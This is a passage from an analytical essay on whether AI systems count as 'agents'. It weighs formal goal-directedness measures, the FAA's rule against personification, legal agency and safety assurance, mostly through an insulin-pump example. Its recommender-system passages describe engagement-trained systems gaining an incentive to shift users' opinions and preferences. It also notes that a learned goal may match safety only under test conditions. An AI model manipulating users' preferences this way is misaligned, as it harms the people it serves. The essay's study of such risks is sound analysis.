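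Kenton and his colleagues apply the same test to a thermostat. If someone alters the heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. Because the thermostat does not adapt, it isn't an agent in Kenton's sense, although it is one in the textbook sense. But if the designers had known about the altered heater, they would probably have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent.

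Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction for systems trained by reinforcement learning. The training process would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the policy generally won't adapt once the developers freeze it. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

This test becomes hard to apply when a language model controls the insulin pump. Suppose the pharmacy doubles the concentration of insulin in the syringe, so that every rate delivers twice the dose. A controller with a fixed formula will lower the rate as the patient's glucose falls, but it will use the same rule as before, so it fails the test. A language model's parameters are also fixed, but if its prompt includes the new label on the syringe, it may write lower rates for the same glucose reading. This changes the rule that links the glucose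 reading to the rate, but not the rule that links the whole prompt to the rate. Whether the model has passed depends on which rule the investigator calls its policy.

The causal test can still reveal risks that a simpler analysis misses. Tom Everitt, one of Kenton's co-authors, had earlier worked with other colleagues to propose a recommender system that would have no incentive to shift its users' opinions, because it would be rewarded for clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of real clicks. Kenton and colleagues point out that the absence of this incentive depends on how developers obtain the user model. If they train it on past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations will change the predicted clicks, and therefore what the system learns to recommend. On that reading, the system does influence its users' opinions in a goal-directed way.

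Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithm labels everything correctly if every agent always chooses optimally and the experimenter can impose any relationship between a variable and its causes. These are strong assumptions, and under weaker ones the algorithm can still find real decisions but may also report false ones. Nobody could impose all these relationships on a pump with a patient attached, so an investigator would need a simulation, and the accuracy of the result would depend on how realistically it modelled the patient.

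### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how strongly a system's behaviour points to a particular goal. Their measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. In slightly simplified notation, the formula is:

MEG(*π*, *U*) = max over *q* of E[ Σ ( log *q*(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*) ) ]

- *π* is the system's actual policy, given as the probability of each action in each situation.
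- *U* is a utility function, which gives every outcome a score and represents the goal that the investigator has in mind.
- *q* is a model of something that pursues *U* with a certain level of skill. Of all the policies that achieve the same average score on *U*, it is the most random one (the one with "maximum entropy"), so it adds no assumptions beyond the goal and the skill.
- "Max over *q*" means that the investigator uses whichever skill level predicts the system best. A clumsy pursuer of a goal therefore doesn't count as aimless.
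- log *q*(*d* | *s*) shows how well that model predicts decision *d* in situation *s*. The investigator subtracts log(1/*n*), the result of guessing at random among the *n* available options.
- Σ adds up the decisions, and E averages over what happens when the system follows *π*.

For a single decision, *q* chooses each option with a probability proportional to exp(*β* × expected utility). A language model uses the same formula to pick its next token, with 1/*T* in place of *β*, where *T* is the temperature. At *β* = 0 the choice is random, and as *β* rises, *q* gets closer to always choosing the option with the highest expected utility.

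The paper gives the example of a mouse that can tell whether the cheese is to its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The utility is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best-fitting model also assigns an 80% probability to moving towards the cheese, which corresponds to *β* = ln 2. Its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.69 for random guessing. The mouse's MEG is therefore −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always moved towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moved at random would score 0.

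Doubling every number in the utility function does not change the score, and a system always scores 0 for a goal it cannot affect. The maximum score rises with the number of decisions and options, so ten two-way choices allow a score of up to 6.9. Anyone comparing two pump controllers should therefore give them the same task.

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a simulated 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blows the agent towards it. As they replaced more of the moves in good policies with random ones, MEG fell towards 0. They then used perfect policies throughout and made the task easier by enlarging the target from one square to four. MEG for the official goal fell again, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that a system is aiming at it. When the researchers instead calculated MEG for whichever goal best fitted the policies,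 the score stayed high, because the policies always headed for the nearest target square and so looked strongly directed at that square alone.

The score depends heavily on which outcomes the investigator chooses to measure. Every deterministic system is maximally goal-directed towards performing its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it writes would not be very insightful. If the investigator leaves out the outcome a system pursues, the score may be misleadingly low. Two almost identical policies can also get very different scores if a single difference at the start leads them into different parts of the environment.

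Another approach is to look at a system's internal states. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo check whether a machine's states are consistent with beliefs about facts it can't observe directly, and whether its outputs are the best given those beliefs and a goal. A pump controller might store a number that behaves like an estimate of the patient's glucose between readings. The controller would pass if that number changed as a rational estimate should and it always set the best rate for that estimate. The test is demanding, since a competent nurse who sometimes misjudged a dose would fail it. Biehl and Virgo do not claim that all agents are rational or have beliefs and goals.

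### Does the answer depend on the observer?

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that every measurement of agency depends on the observer's choices, which it calls a reference frame. It starts from a definition in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. It argues that the observer must make a choice to apply each of these four conditions.

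To decide whether a system is the source of its actions, an investigator has to choose which variables to include, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their method's results depend on that choice. The system's boundary could go around a person or around the person and the stick she is holding. At the hospital, it could go around the language model alone or around everything from the glucose sensor to the needle. Whether a system adapts also depends on which changes count, as with the double-strength insulin.

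Goals cause the most trouble because an observer can find a goal for anything that produces an output. A broken thermostat that sets every room to 20°C could have the goal of setting rooms to 20°C, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. To exclude such goals, the observer needs a principle that the behaviour itself does not provide, such as a preference for simple goals.

The reversed verdict on the triangle that switched balloons supports Abel and colleagues' claim that such choices matter. They also call the choices arbitrary, which is harder to accept, because some choices are plainly better than others for a given purpose. Someone investigating an overdose, for example, has good reason to draw the boundary around everything that could have altered the dose. In physics, speed depends on the reference frame, but physicists have exact rules for converting speeds between frames,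 so observers can still agree on what happened. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they have neither defined their frames mathematically nor formally proved their claim, and they leave open how to choose a frame.

Experiments can also rule out some goals that observation alone can't. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the experimenter can observe everything and design new environments, and the agent optimises perfectly and generalises perfectly to those environments. Real systems rarely meet these conditions, but the result counts against the idea that goals are always a matter of interpretation.

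Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively and that a score shows only how well a modelling framework fits a system. Some of their counterexamples to MEG are weak. In one, a maze has no cheese, so no strategy is better than any other, and they object that a mouse wandering at random then looks the same as one searching for cheese. But MEG is 0 for every mouse in this maze, which seems right because the maze provides no evidence either way.

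Their argument about how finely to specify a goal is much stronger. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or simply to stop being hungry, and its behaviour in one maze may fit all three. The same ambiguity could be dangerous in an insulin pump. The goals "keep the patient's glucose in range" and "keep the glucose reading in range" predict the same behaviour while the sensor works, but different behaviour when it fails.

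Rajcic and Søgaard also object that the measures work poorly when several agents respond to one another. If two mice compete for the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable as the number of possible decisions grows. Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system would solve the problem. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a second program to tell from a network's raw parameters which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. This evidence is limited because, as they partly concede, a different way of reading the networks might have worked. They also accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful in practice if researchers are open about the assumptions behind them and use them only in suitable settings.

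Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, reply that frame-dependence would make agency a property of a perspective instead of an objective feature of the system. This objection only spells out an implication of the view, which Abel and colleagues could accept. As an alternative, Kagan and colleagues sort systems into three classes: those that react without memory, those that have memory but process information by a fixed rule, and those whose own activity changes the rule. They argue that only the third class can contain genuine agents, though membership isn't enough to make a system an agent.

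Their own examples suggest that the classification still depends on the observer. They put "classical on/off thermostats" in the first class and "bang-bang" thermostats in the second, although "bang-bang" is an engineering term for on/off control. The distinction may be that some thermostats switch on at one temperature and off at another, and so have to keep track of whether the heater is already running. If so, the class depends on how much detail the modeller includes, as adaptability did for Floridi and Sanders.

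Two other papers try to define agency without an observer by requiring the system to set its own boundary or goal. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* warns of an infinite regress if one agent always has to draw another's boundary, and proposes that a true agent determines its own. *A Matter of Time* (2026) grounds the most basic goal in a system's own survival rather than in a target set by a designer. These proposals may suit living things, but they are little help to a hospital, because a pump's designers set both its boundary and its target.

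*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) gives a more practical reply by defining an agent relative to how an observer labels the system's states, what counts as outside the system, and how far ahead the observer looks. Any comparison between systems has to use the same choices for both. Two hospitals could disagree about whether their pump controllers are "really" agents and still agree on which controller has more influence over the patient's glucose, if both use the same variables and look 24 hours ahead.

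### What a positive result would not show about safety

A positive result can help a safety engineer find hazards. If a test shows that a system adapts its behavior to keep the glucose reading in range, she knows to ask what it will do when the reading is wrong. But none of these tests measures how often the system causes harm or how severe the harm is.

MEG does not distinguish between pursuing a goal and working against it. A system that reliably makes an outcome worse is as predictable as one that reliably improves it, so both get the same score. For example, a hypothetical insulin pump controller that can only raise or lower the rate would score 0.69 if it always made the right choice, and would score the same if it were wired backwards and always made the wrong one. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give the second controller a negative score, but they use the unsigned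 version for simplicity.

Rare errors barely affect the score. If the same controller chose wrongly once in a thousand decisions, its score would fall only from 0.693 to 0.685. The formula has no term for the severity of an error, so the score would be the same whether the wrong choice was harmless or fatal. Orseau's method also tolerates errors, because it counts them in an agent's error rate *ε*.

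A high score also applies only to the conditions of the test. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a goal may predict behaviour well in one setting merely because it usually coincides with the system's real goal there. A controller that appeared to pursue a safe glucose level in adults might have learned a different goal that coincides with safety only in adults, and the hospital could not tell this from the score before using the controller on newborns.

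A negative result would be no more reassuring, because a pump controller with a fixed formula fails Kenton's test for agency whether the formula is correct or has a misplaced decimal point.

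## The engineering objection to the word "agent": who is responsible

A pilot or nurse who works with automated equipment needs to know which mistakes to catch and which the manufacturer has committed to preventing. Some engineers object to human-sounding words for software because such words can blur that division of responsibility. The US Federal Aviation Administration makes an official version of this objection in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, signed in July 2024.

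### The argument against personification

Under a principle headed "Avoid Personification", the FAA treats AI as an algorithm or a computer and not as a human. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When automation takes over a task that people used to do, responsibility for doing it safely passes from the operator to the designer.
2. The designer must therefore state what people are still responsible for and what the system is required to do.
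3. A personified system looks like something that could itself be responsible, which makes it unclear who answers for a failure.
4. It also seems to have human abilities and to fail as a human would, although its malfunctions are notably different.
5. Pilots need a solid understanding of how automation works and fails, so both false impressions can make flying less safe.

By this reasoning, if a language model set the insulin rate instead of the nurses, the designer of the linked system would be responsible for getting the rate right. The designer might be the pump's manufacturer, or the hospital if its own staff built the link. The FAA assigns "responsibilities" to people and "requirements" to systems. If a pump fails a requirement to stay below 10 units an hour, only a person or an organisation can be held responsible for the failure.

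The point about malfunctions would hold even if everyone agreed on who was responsible. A tired nurse who misreads a chart may hesitate, or ask a colleague because the figure looks odd. A language model can write 40 instead of 4.0 as fluently as it writes a correct answer, and if a hospital uses the same model for twenty beds, the model can repeat the error at all of them. In Halldale's *Sorry, Siri. Apologies, Alexa. You Cannot Be a Virtual Co-Pilot*, Avinash Pinto of the MITRE Corporation, a research organisation that works with the FAA, similarly warned that pilots who think of AI as human-like may misjudge how to operate and troubleshoot it.

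The FAA allows AI to perform the functions of an autopilot but not to be a copilot. AI may have some control over the flight, but it is not accountable for anything. Its designer and maintainer are, unless the law places that responsibility elsewhere. An autopilot is an agent in the textbook sense, because it senses the aircraft's height and heading and moves the controls to hold them, and the FAA accepts it. Software companies use "autopilot" and "copilot" in almost the opposite way. In Kolt's contrast, the "copilot" is the more modest product. To an airline pilot, calling a system a copilot is the bolder claim, because a copilot is a qualified colleague who shares the work of command.

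The FAA does use some mental words itself, such as when it defines AI to cover machines that "perceive" their environments and make decisions. But it objects to treating such a machine as a human who can carry responsibility. It bases this objection on aviation's long experience with complex automation, and cites no experiment showing that crews fly less safely when software has a human name. The experiments discussed later address whether personification changes how much people trust a system.

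### Does responsibility really move to the designer?

Trung Pham, the FAA's chief adviser on AI, explained the principle to Adams in *I'm Here to Learn* with the example of satellite navigation in a car. A voice tells the driver to turn left, but the driver decides whether to turn and is responsible for any accident. She can't shift part of the blame to the device by calling it her copilot. Pham said the same applies in an aircraft, even if AI one day projects a hologram of a person into the next seat. The AI would still be software, and the pilot would still be responsible for operating the aircraft.

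This seems to conflict with the roadmap, in which responsibility passes to the designer. The navigation device only gives advice, like the version of the hospital's system that displays a number, so it is reasonable to leave responsibility with the driver. An autopilot acts, but US flight rules still make the pilot in command directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft, whatever equipment is flying it. The two positions are compatible if the designer is responsible for whether the equipment meets its requirements and the pilot is responsible for how she uses it. They conflict when the equipment goes wrong in a way the pilot could not have noticed in time.

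### Criticism and revision since 2024

The FAA's outside advisers accepted the principle but disliked some of its wording. In REDAC's *Guidance on the FY 2027 Research and Development Portfolio* (2024), a subcommittee on human factors (the study of how people work with equipment) asked the FAA, among other changes, to revise its statement that it avoids "human-centric language" about AI. Specialists use "human-centric" to describe equipment designed around its users' needs, and the subcommittee feared that readers would think the FAA opposed such design.

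The subcommittee also questioned the statement that AI cannot be part of crew resource management, the training that teaches crews to make good use of everything available to them. It wanted to count AI among the resources a crew manages. The two positions conflict little, since a crew can manage equipment without treating it as a member of the crew.

The disagreement about reasoning has more substance. The FAA wrote that pilots must understand that they cannot reason or negotiate with a system containing AI as they could with another human. The subcommittee replied that AI might be able to do both in future. Language models already change their answers when a user gives them an argument, so the FAA's wording does not describe all current software well. (Another REDAC subcommittee noted that the agency had confined its early work to AI that always gives the same output for the same input,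 which leaves out most chatbots.) But the FAA's conclusion about responsibility still holds. If a nurse argues with the model and it lowers a high rate, the model still cannot be held responsible for the next one. The system can also fail in a new way, because a mistaken argument might change the rate just as easily.

The FAA (2025) reprinted the request for new wording in its reply to the committee but gave no response under it. The subcommittee had filed the request as a general observation, not as a formal recommendation, so the silence may not be a refusal.

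The FAA said it would update the roadmap periodically, but as of October 2026 it does not appear to have published a second version. The *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) is a separate FAA document with a wider subject. It sets out common terms for approving highly automated aircraft and the people who fly them. The Air Current, a trade publication, reported from a preview that the FAA does not regard automation and AI as the same thing. The personification principle therefore seems to stand as the agency wrote it in 2024.

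European regulators are more comfortable describing AI as a colleague. *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (Weitering, 2024) reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency expects "human-AI teaming" this decade and fully autonomous airliners around 2050, but the FAA gives no such dates.

### Safety belongs to the whole system

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is an emergent property, meaning that it arises from how the parts of a system interact and cannot be found in any one part. A system can cause an accident even when every component meets its specification, which is a reason not to look to the software alone.

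Her best-known example is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Investigators concluded that the most likely cause was a false signal from the landing legs as they unfolded. The software registered the signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still above the surface. The legs behaved as engineers expected and the software followed its instructions, so the fault lay in how the designers had put them together.

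Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person or a machine, issues commands, receives feedback and relies on a model of the process it controls. Accidents often happen when that model no longer matches the process. Other controllers, such as the pharmacy, the hospital's managers, the manufacturer and the regulator, sit above the pump and the nurse, and each can fail to impose a limit that the level below needs.

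Her method of hazard analysis examines each command for four kinds of error. For the insulin pump, they could look like this:

| Kind of unsafe command | Example at the pump |
|---|---|
| A necessary command is missing | Nobody lowers the rate as the patient's glucose falls |
| Someone or something gives a command that causes a hazard | The model raises the rate because of a faulty reading |
| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The rate falls an hour after it should have |
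| The command lasts too long or stops too soon | A high rate continues after the patient's feeding stops |

An engineer can fill in this table without deciding whether the language model is an agent. Leveson's approach does give some support to people who like the word "agent", because it analyses a nurse and a computer in similar terms, as controllers with goals and models of the world. The *STPA Handbook*, which Leveson wrote with John Thomas, lists "responsibilities" for an aircraft's braking computer, meaning jobs that the computer has to do. In a court or a disciplinary hearing, responsibility means having to answer for the result. The FAA's separation of responsibilities from requirements helps prevent confusion between the two meanings.

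But Leveson's view also makes the FAA's account of "the designer" look too simple. The model's developer may know nothing about the pump, and the pump's manufacturer may not know what the model will write. If the hospital connects the model to the pump, somebody has to be responsible for the combination, and neither company's design documents will necessarily identify that person.

### The moral crumple zone

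When nobody has settled in advance who is responsible, the blame tends to fall on whoever was closest. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls this person the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of the same name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, a human operator who had only limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

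One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators, who misunderstood what was happening in the reactor. A light on their control panel had gone out, suggesting that an important valve was closed. But the light showed only that the control system had sent the command to close the valve, which was stuck open.

A hospital could easily create the same arrangement. Suppose the language model proposes a rate every hour and a nurse has to press "confirm" for each of her patients. If she sees only the proposed rate and has a few seconds to consider it, her confirmation makes her look responsible, but she has little chance of catching an error. The hospital could give her real control by showing her the glucose trend and the last few rates, and by allowing her enough time to compare them.

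Elish's argument complicates the case for calling AI a tool. People ordinarily hold the user of a tool responsible for what it does, so the word "tool" can shift blame from the designer to a nurse or pilot who had little control, just as "agent" can shift it to a machine. Pham's comparison with satellite navigation is open to this objection if it is extended to equipment that acts by itself. The objection is weaker against the roadmap itself, which names the designer and maintainer as accountable.

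### Software in agency law

American agency law also keeps responsibility with people, though for different reasons. A program can't give the consent or owe the loyalty that the Restatement requires of an agent, and it can't pay damages. So the Restatement's commentary states that a computer program cannot be an agent. It treats programs as instruments of their users, even when the programs malfunction in ways nobody anticipated.

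Most US scholars accept this position, but Samir Chopra and Laurence White are prominent exceptions. Their *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011) proposes extending agency law to some software, partly because this would explain how a company can be bound by a contract that none of its staff has seen.

Their proposal could help organisations avoid liability when something goes wrong. An employer can sometimes escape liability by showing that an employee was acting outside the scope of the job. If the language model were legally an agent, a hospital might try the same defence after an overdose, leaving the patient to sue a program with no money. Air Canada tried something similar in 2024, after its website's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. A tribunal in British Columbia described the airline as suggesting, in effect, that the chatbot was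 a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered Air Canada to compensate the passenger. The case supports the FAA's fear that people will try to use a personified system to avoid responsibility.

Contract statutes do use the term "electronic agent". The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, applies it to a program that someone uses to start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing each step. If the hospital's stock system automatically orders more insulin and the supplier's system accepts, the hospital and the supplier have a contract even if no employee knew about the order. The act's official comments call such a program a tool of the person who uses it. So the law can use the word "agent" without shifting any responsibility to the software, as long as it also makes clear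 who is bound.

Legal scholars have found other uses for agency law. Kolt uses it, along with the economics of delegation, to identify what can go wrong. A human agent may know more than the principal, exceed their authority, serve someone else's interests or hand the work to a third party, and an AI system can create the same problems. He doubts that the usual remedies, such as incentives and monitoring, will work well on systems that act very fast and for reasons nobody can interpret. Desai and Riedl, who want engineers to use the law as a specification, also treat the comparison as an analogy. For the pump, an agent's duty to stay within its authority could become an access rule that blocks high rates, and the duty to keep the principal informed could become an alarm, with the hospital still responsible for both.

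### The case for naming agency

Refusing to call any system an agent may carry risks of its own. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, use the word deliberately, to counter the belief that developers fully control what their software does. They define agency as a matter of degree and name four characteristics that tend to increase it, especially in combination:

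- **Underspecification:** the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it.
- **Directness of impact:** its actions affect the world without a person stepping in.
- **Goal-directedness:** it behaves as if someone had designed it to achieve a measurable objective.
- **Long-term planning:** its decisions depend on one another over time, or it makes predictions far ahead.

In their example, a person reviewing literature with a search engine has to choose the queries, read the papers and write up the findings. A system that needed only the topic, and found and summarised the papers itself, would be more agentic. They describe many factory robots as highly autonomous but without agency, because such robots work within strict confines and affect only the product they are making. A pump controller with a fixed formula resembles these robots. A language model that is told to "keep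 this patient's glucose in range until morning" and can change the pump's rate scores higher on underspecification, and probably on planning.

Chan and colleagues insist that none of this moves moral responsibility from people to software. They point out that an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. A hospital that connects an untested model to a pump is in a similar position, because that choice was careless whether or not the model is an agent.

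They also discuss writers who call AI agency a myth that hides the people behind the technology. They share these writers' concern about hidden human labour and responsibility but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that people who assume AI systems cannot have agency will not notice when they are giving up their own.

Their most persuasive example is a recommender system whose developers trained it to increase engagement over a long period, which gave it an incentive to change its users' preferences. An investigator who thinks of the system as a tool will look for a bug or a careless user and may find neither, because each recommendation is harmless by itself and the system is doing what its training rewarded. She would find the problem more directly by asking what goal the system pursues and by what means.

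Their example of a rent-setting algorithm is weaker. They cite evidence that this single algorithm contributed to higher rents across the United States, but it recommended prices that landlords could decline, so it scores low on directness of impact. The harm seems to come from many landlords using the same software at once, and calling the software a shared tool would show that at least as clearly as calling it an agent.

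The FAA agrees with much of the factual premise. It acknowledges that traditional methods assume a designer who can explain every aspect of the design, and that nobody can trace the numbers in a trained network back to the aircraft's requirements. But it still expects the developer to provide assurance that the system is acceptable. On this view, unpredictable behaviour is a reason to withhold approval and does not excuse the developer after an accident.

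### Predicting behaviour and assigning duty

Much of the conflict disappears once using the word "agent" to predict behaviour is separated from using it to assign duties. "The agent will lower the rate when the glucose reading falls, even if the sensor has slipped" is a prediction that an engineer can test. "The agent is responsible for keeping the patient's glucose in range" assigns a duty to something that nobody can sue, retrain as they would a colleague, or strike off a professional register. Chan and colleagues need only the first kind of sentence, and the FAA's argument about responsibility is against the second.

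Its argument about malfunctions, however, also concerns prediction. Someone who calls the pump's model an agent in Chan's sense expects it to pursue a goal with few instructions. The term gives no reason to expect the model to get tired, feel uneasy about a strange order or refuse to harm a patient. A nurse who hears "agent" and relies on the model to question an absurd dose is predicting its behaviour as if it were a person. The word helps predict behaviour only if the person using it says which behaviour she expects.

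In its written procedures, the hospital could make a person or an organisation the subject of every sentence about a duty, and limit sentences about the software to requirements and tested behaviour. "The agent checks the dose" would not meet this standard, because it leaves unclear who is responsible if the check doesn't happen. The hospital could instead write: "The software must block any rate above 10 units an hour. The pharmacy is responsible for testing this limit every month."

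The remaining disagreement is about whether people will confuse the two uses when they are busy or frightened. The FAA has good reason to avoid that risk in a cockpit, since pilots already have exact names, such as "autopilot", for equipment that acts, and don't need to use words for people. Researchers studying recommender systems have no equally established word for software that pursues a goal in ways nobody specified, so "agent" would be harder for them to give up.

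## The engineering objection to "general-purpose": safety is judged for a particular use

Even if a hospital settles who is responsible for its insulin pump, it still has to show that the pump is safe. Many safety engineers argue that nobody can show this for a general-purpose system as such, because the harm a machine can do depends on where people use it and what they use it for.

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes a humanoid robot in two workplaces. In a care home, it may have to work close to frail people who move unpredictably. The protections there include a limit on the force of its contact with people and carefully developed control software. In a factory, the people at risk are more likely to be maintenance staff. The most important protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work and switch it back on from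 a safe distance.

The factory's switch would not protect a resident whom the robot is helping out of a chair, and the care home's force limit might leave the robot too weak for factory work. The robot is the same in both places, so an engineer who examined only the robot could not tell which protections it needed.

Engineers and AI developers disagree partly because they use the word "safety" differently. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) points out that AI researchers use it as an umbrella term for many kinds of harm. In the older engineering sense, safety is about the harm a system may do to its surroundings, while harm to the system from its surroundings is a matter of security. A developer who calls a language model safe may mean that it refuses to explain how to build a bomb, but such a model could still regularly get insulin doses wrong.

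### No certificate for a generic vehicle

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), written for the security assessment company Trail of Bits, safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf applies the engineers' principle to general AI models. She argues that the risks of a general model are intractable to assess because it has so many possible uses, each with its own hazards. For example, the likelihood and severity of a wrong answer are different when the model is setting a patient's drug dose than when it is writing a birthday card.

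Khlaaf's remedy is the operational design domain, which engineers first used for self-driving cars. A car that drives safely on a highway in clear weather may not cope with city streets or snow, so its makers have to state the conditions for which they designed it. She wants the same for AI, with a separate risk assessment for each intended use.

Khlaaf supports this with a comparison to aviation, where authorities approve a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements and have no standard method for approving a "generic" vehicle. She adds that it would be unproductive to assume that someone must first evaluate a general model for every conceivable task. Her argument therefore allows a hospital to use a general model for one job if somebody assesses the model for that job, but not to rely on a certificate that claims to cover every job.

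An aircraft's certificate is quite general, since the same type of airliner may fly thousands of routes with all sorts of cargo. But its limits are mostly physical quantities, such as weight, speed and altitude, and engineers understand how these affect the aircraft, so they can learn a lot about the conditions between the limits by testing near them. Nobody has found a comparable set of quantities for the prompts a language model may receive. A model that correctly handles a very short prompt and a very long one may still fail on one of medium length because of how someone wrote a number.

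Another objection is that hospitals already employ general-purpose workers, since a nurse's licence does not list every task she may perform. But licensing relies on long experience of how people learn and fail. Someone who can work out one dose, for example, can usually work out another. A hospital would need evidence that a language model's competence also carries over from task to task before treating the model like a licensed nurse.

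To find the hazards of a particular use, Khlaaf's assessors consider five categories: the application, the people involved, the part of the system through which harm could arise, legally protected characteristics such as race and age, and the assets at stake. In one of her examples, a program for recognising skin cancer may class a cancer as harmless because its training data doesn't properly represent darker skin. Khlaaf rates the severity as "critical", the second-highest of four levels, and the frequency as "probable". The hazard would arise less often in a clinic with few dark-skinned patients, but would be just as dangerous for each patient whose cancer was missed.

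Khlaaf leaves open how to estimate these likelihoods for AI systems. Her method is therefore better for finding risks than for estimating their size.

### Doing what people want is not enough

Developers often present alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people want, as the main part of AI safety. Khlaaf argues that this confuses safety with a requirement, which states what people want the system to do. Safety is about the harm the system may cause, including harm it causes while doing exactly what they wanted.

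In the early 2000s, for example, many doctors believed that keeping critically ill patients' glucose close to normal would save lives. The NICE-SUGAR trial, published in 2009, compared this tight target with a looser one in about 6,000 patients. Within 90 days, 27.5% of the patients with the tight target had died, and 24.9% of the others. A pump controller that perfectly followed those doctors' intentions would have given the more dangerous treatment.

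An alignment researcher could reply that the doctors also wanted their patients to live, and that a properly aligned controller would have prioritized this. But the controller would have needed information that the doctors didn't have until they looked for harm. Khlaaf likewise argues that developers still need a separate risk assessment even if they include avoiding harm among a system's goals, because a system built to well-meant specifications can cause harm that nobody has considered.

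Engineers have made a similar mistake. According to McDermid and colleagues, traditional safety work focused on failures and assumed that a machine working as intended was safe. The car industry has since developed a separate standard for the "safety of the intended function", which covers cases where nothing has broken but the intended behaviour is dangerous.

### Failures that come from the design

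The pump's motor may fail because its bearings wear out. Nobody knows which motor will fail next, but a manufacturer that has observed thousands can calculate an average time between failures. Engineers call this kind of failure random. A systematic failure comes from the design and recurs whenever the triggering conditions recur, so fitting a new part of the same design won't prevent it.

For example, suppose the language model treats all glucose readings as millimoles per litre, the unit British hospitals use. Someone connects a meter that reports milligrams per decilitre, the usual American unit. A healthy reading of 100 mg/dL equals 5.6 mmol/L, but the model treats it as 100 mmol/L, an extreme level, and sets a huge dose. It may make this error with every reading from that meter and never with readings from other meters. The error rate would then depend on how many such meters the hospital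 owns, so the same model could have a rate of zero in one hospital and one in ten in another.

A second copy of the model gives little protection against this kind of failure, because two copies that receive the same reading will probably make the same mistake. By contrast, if two motors each fail once in 1,000 hours, and for unrelated reasons, both will fail in the same hour only about once in a million hours.

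Khlaaf therefore objects to AI researchers borrowing methods from hardware safety. In one such method, failure modes and effects analysis, engineers start with the known ways each part can fail and work out what each failure would do to the whole machine. A language model has billions of parameters, and none has a function of its own with a known failure rate. The method also misses the accidents that Leveson describes, in which no part has failed.

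Engineers use more rigorous methods to develop ordinary software when its failure would have worse consequences. These methods include exhaustive testing and, in some cases, mathematical proofs that the program meets its specification. Khlaaf says they help much less with learned models, because a model's design determines only how it learns, not what it learns.

She goes too far when she calls it technically infeasible to measure software safety through random failures. A hospital can count how often a language model writes a wrong rate across a large set of realistic cases. This is especially useful because the model may get the same case right on one run and wrong on the next. But the error rate depends on the cases as well as the model, so it may be badly wrong for another ward.

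### The syringe pump, worked through

McDermid and colleagues describe how engineers start from a hazard, such as a wrong dose rate on a syringe pump, trace the human and technical failures that could cause it, and choose controls that reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Suppose the hospital wants the language model to set the insulin rate without a nurse's approval. With invented figures, the analysis of one hazard might look like this:

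1. The domain is adults in one intensive care unit who receive continuous feeding and a single concentration of insulin. They have hourly glucose readings in mmol/L, and there is a trained nurse for every two patients.
2. The hazard is that the pump runs at a rate high enough to make the patient's glucose dangerously low before the next reading.
3. The severity is "catastrophic", the highest level on Khlaaf's scale, because very low glucose can cause permanent brain damage or death.
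4. The tolerable risk is one case of dangerously low glucose from this cause in every 10 million hourly settings. For a unit with 20 occupied beds, that is about once in 57 years.
5. Tests within the domain show that the model writes a hazardous rate once in 1,000 settings, so other safeguards must stop all but one in 10,000 of these. The hospital divides the job between a limiter, which blocks high rates and sudden increases, and a glucose alarm that stops the pump. Each may miss no more than one dangerous case in 100.

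The calculation is:

(1/1,000) × (1/100) × (1/100) = 1/10,000,000

The requirements for the limiter and the alarm are derived safety requirements. They come from the hazard analysis, not from the original request for a pump that controls glucose, and the tolerable risk determines their numerical values.

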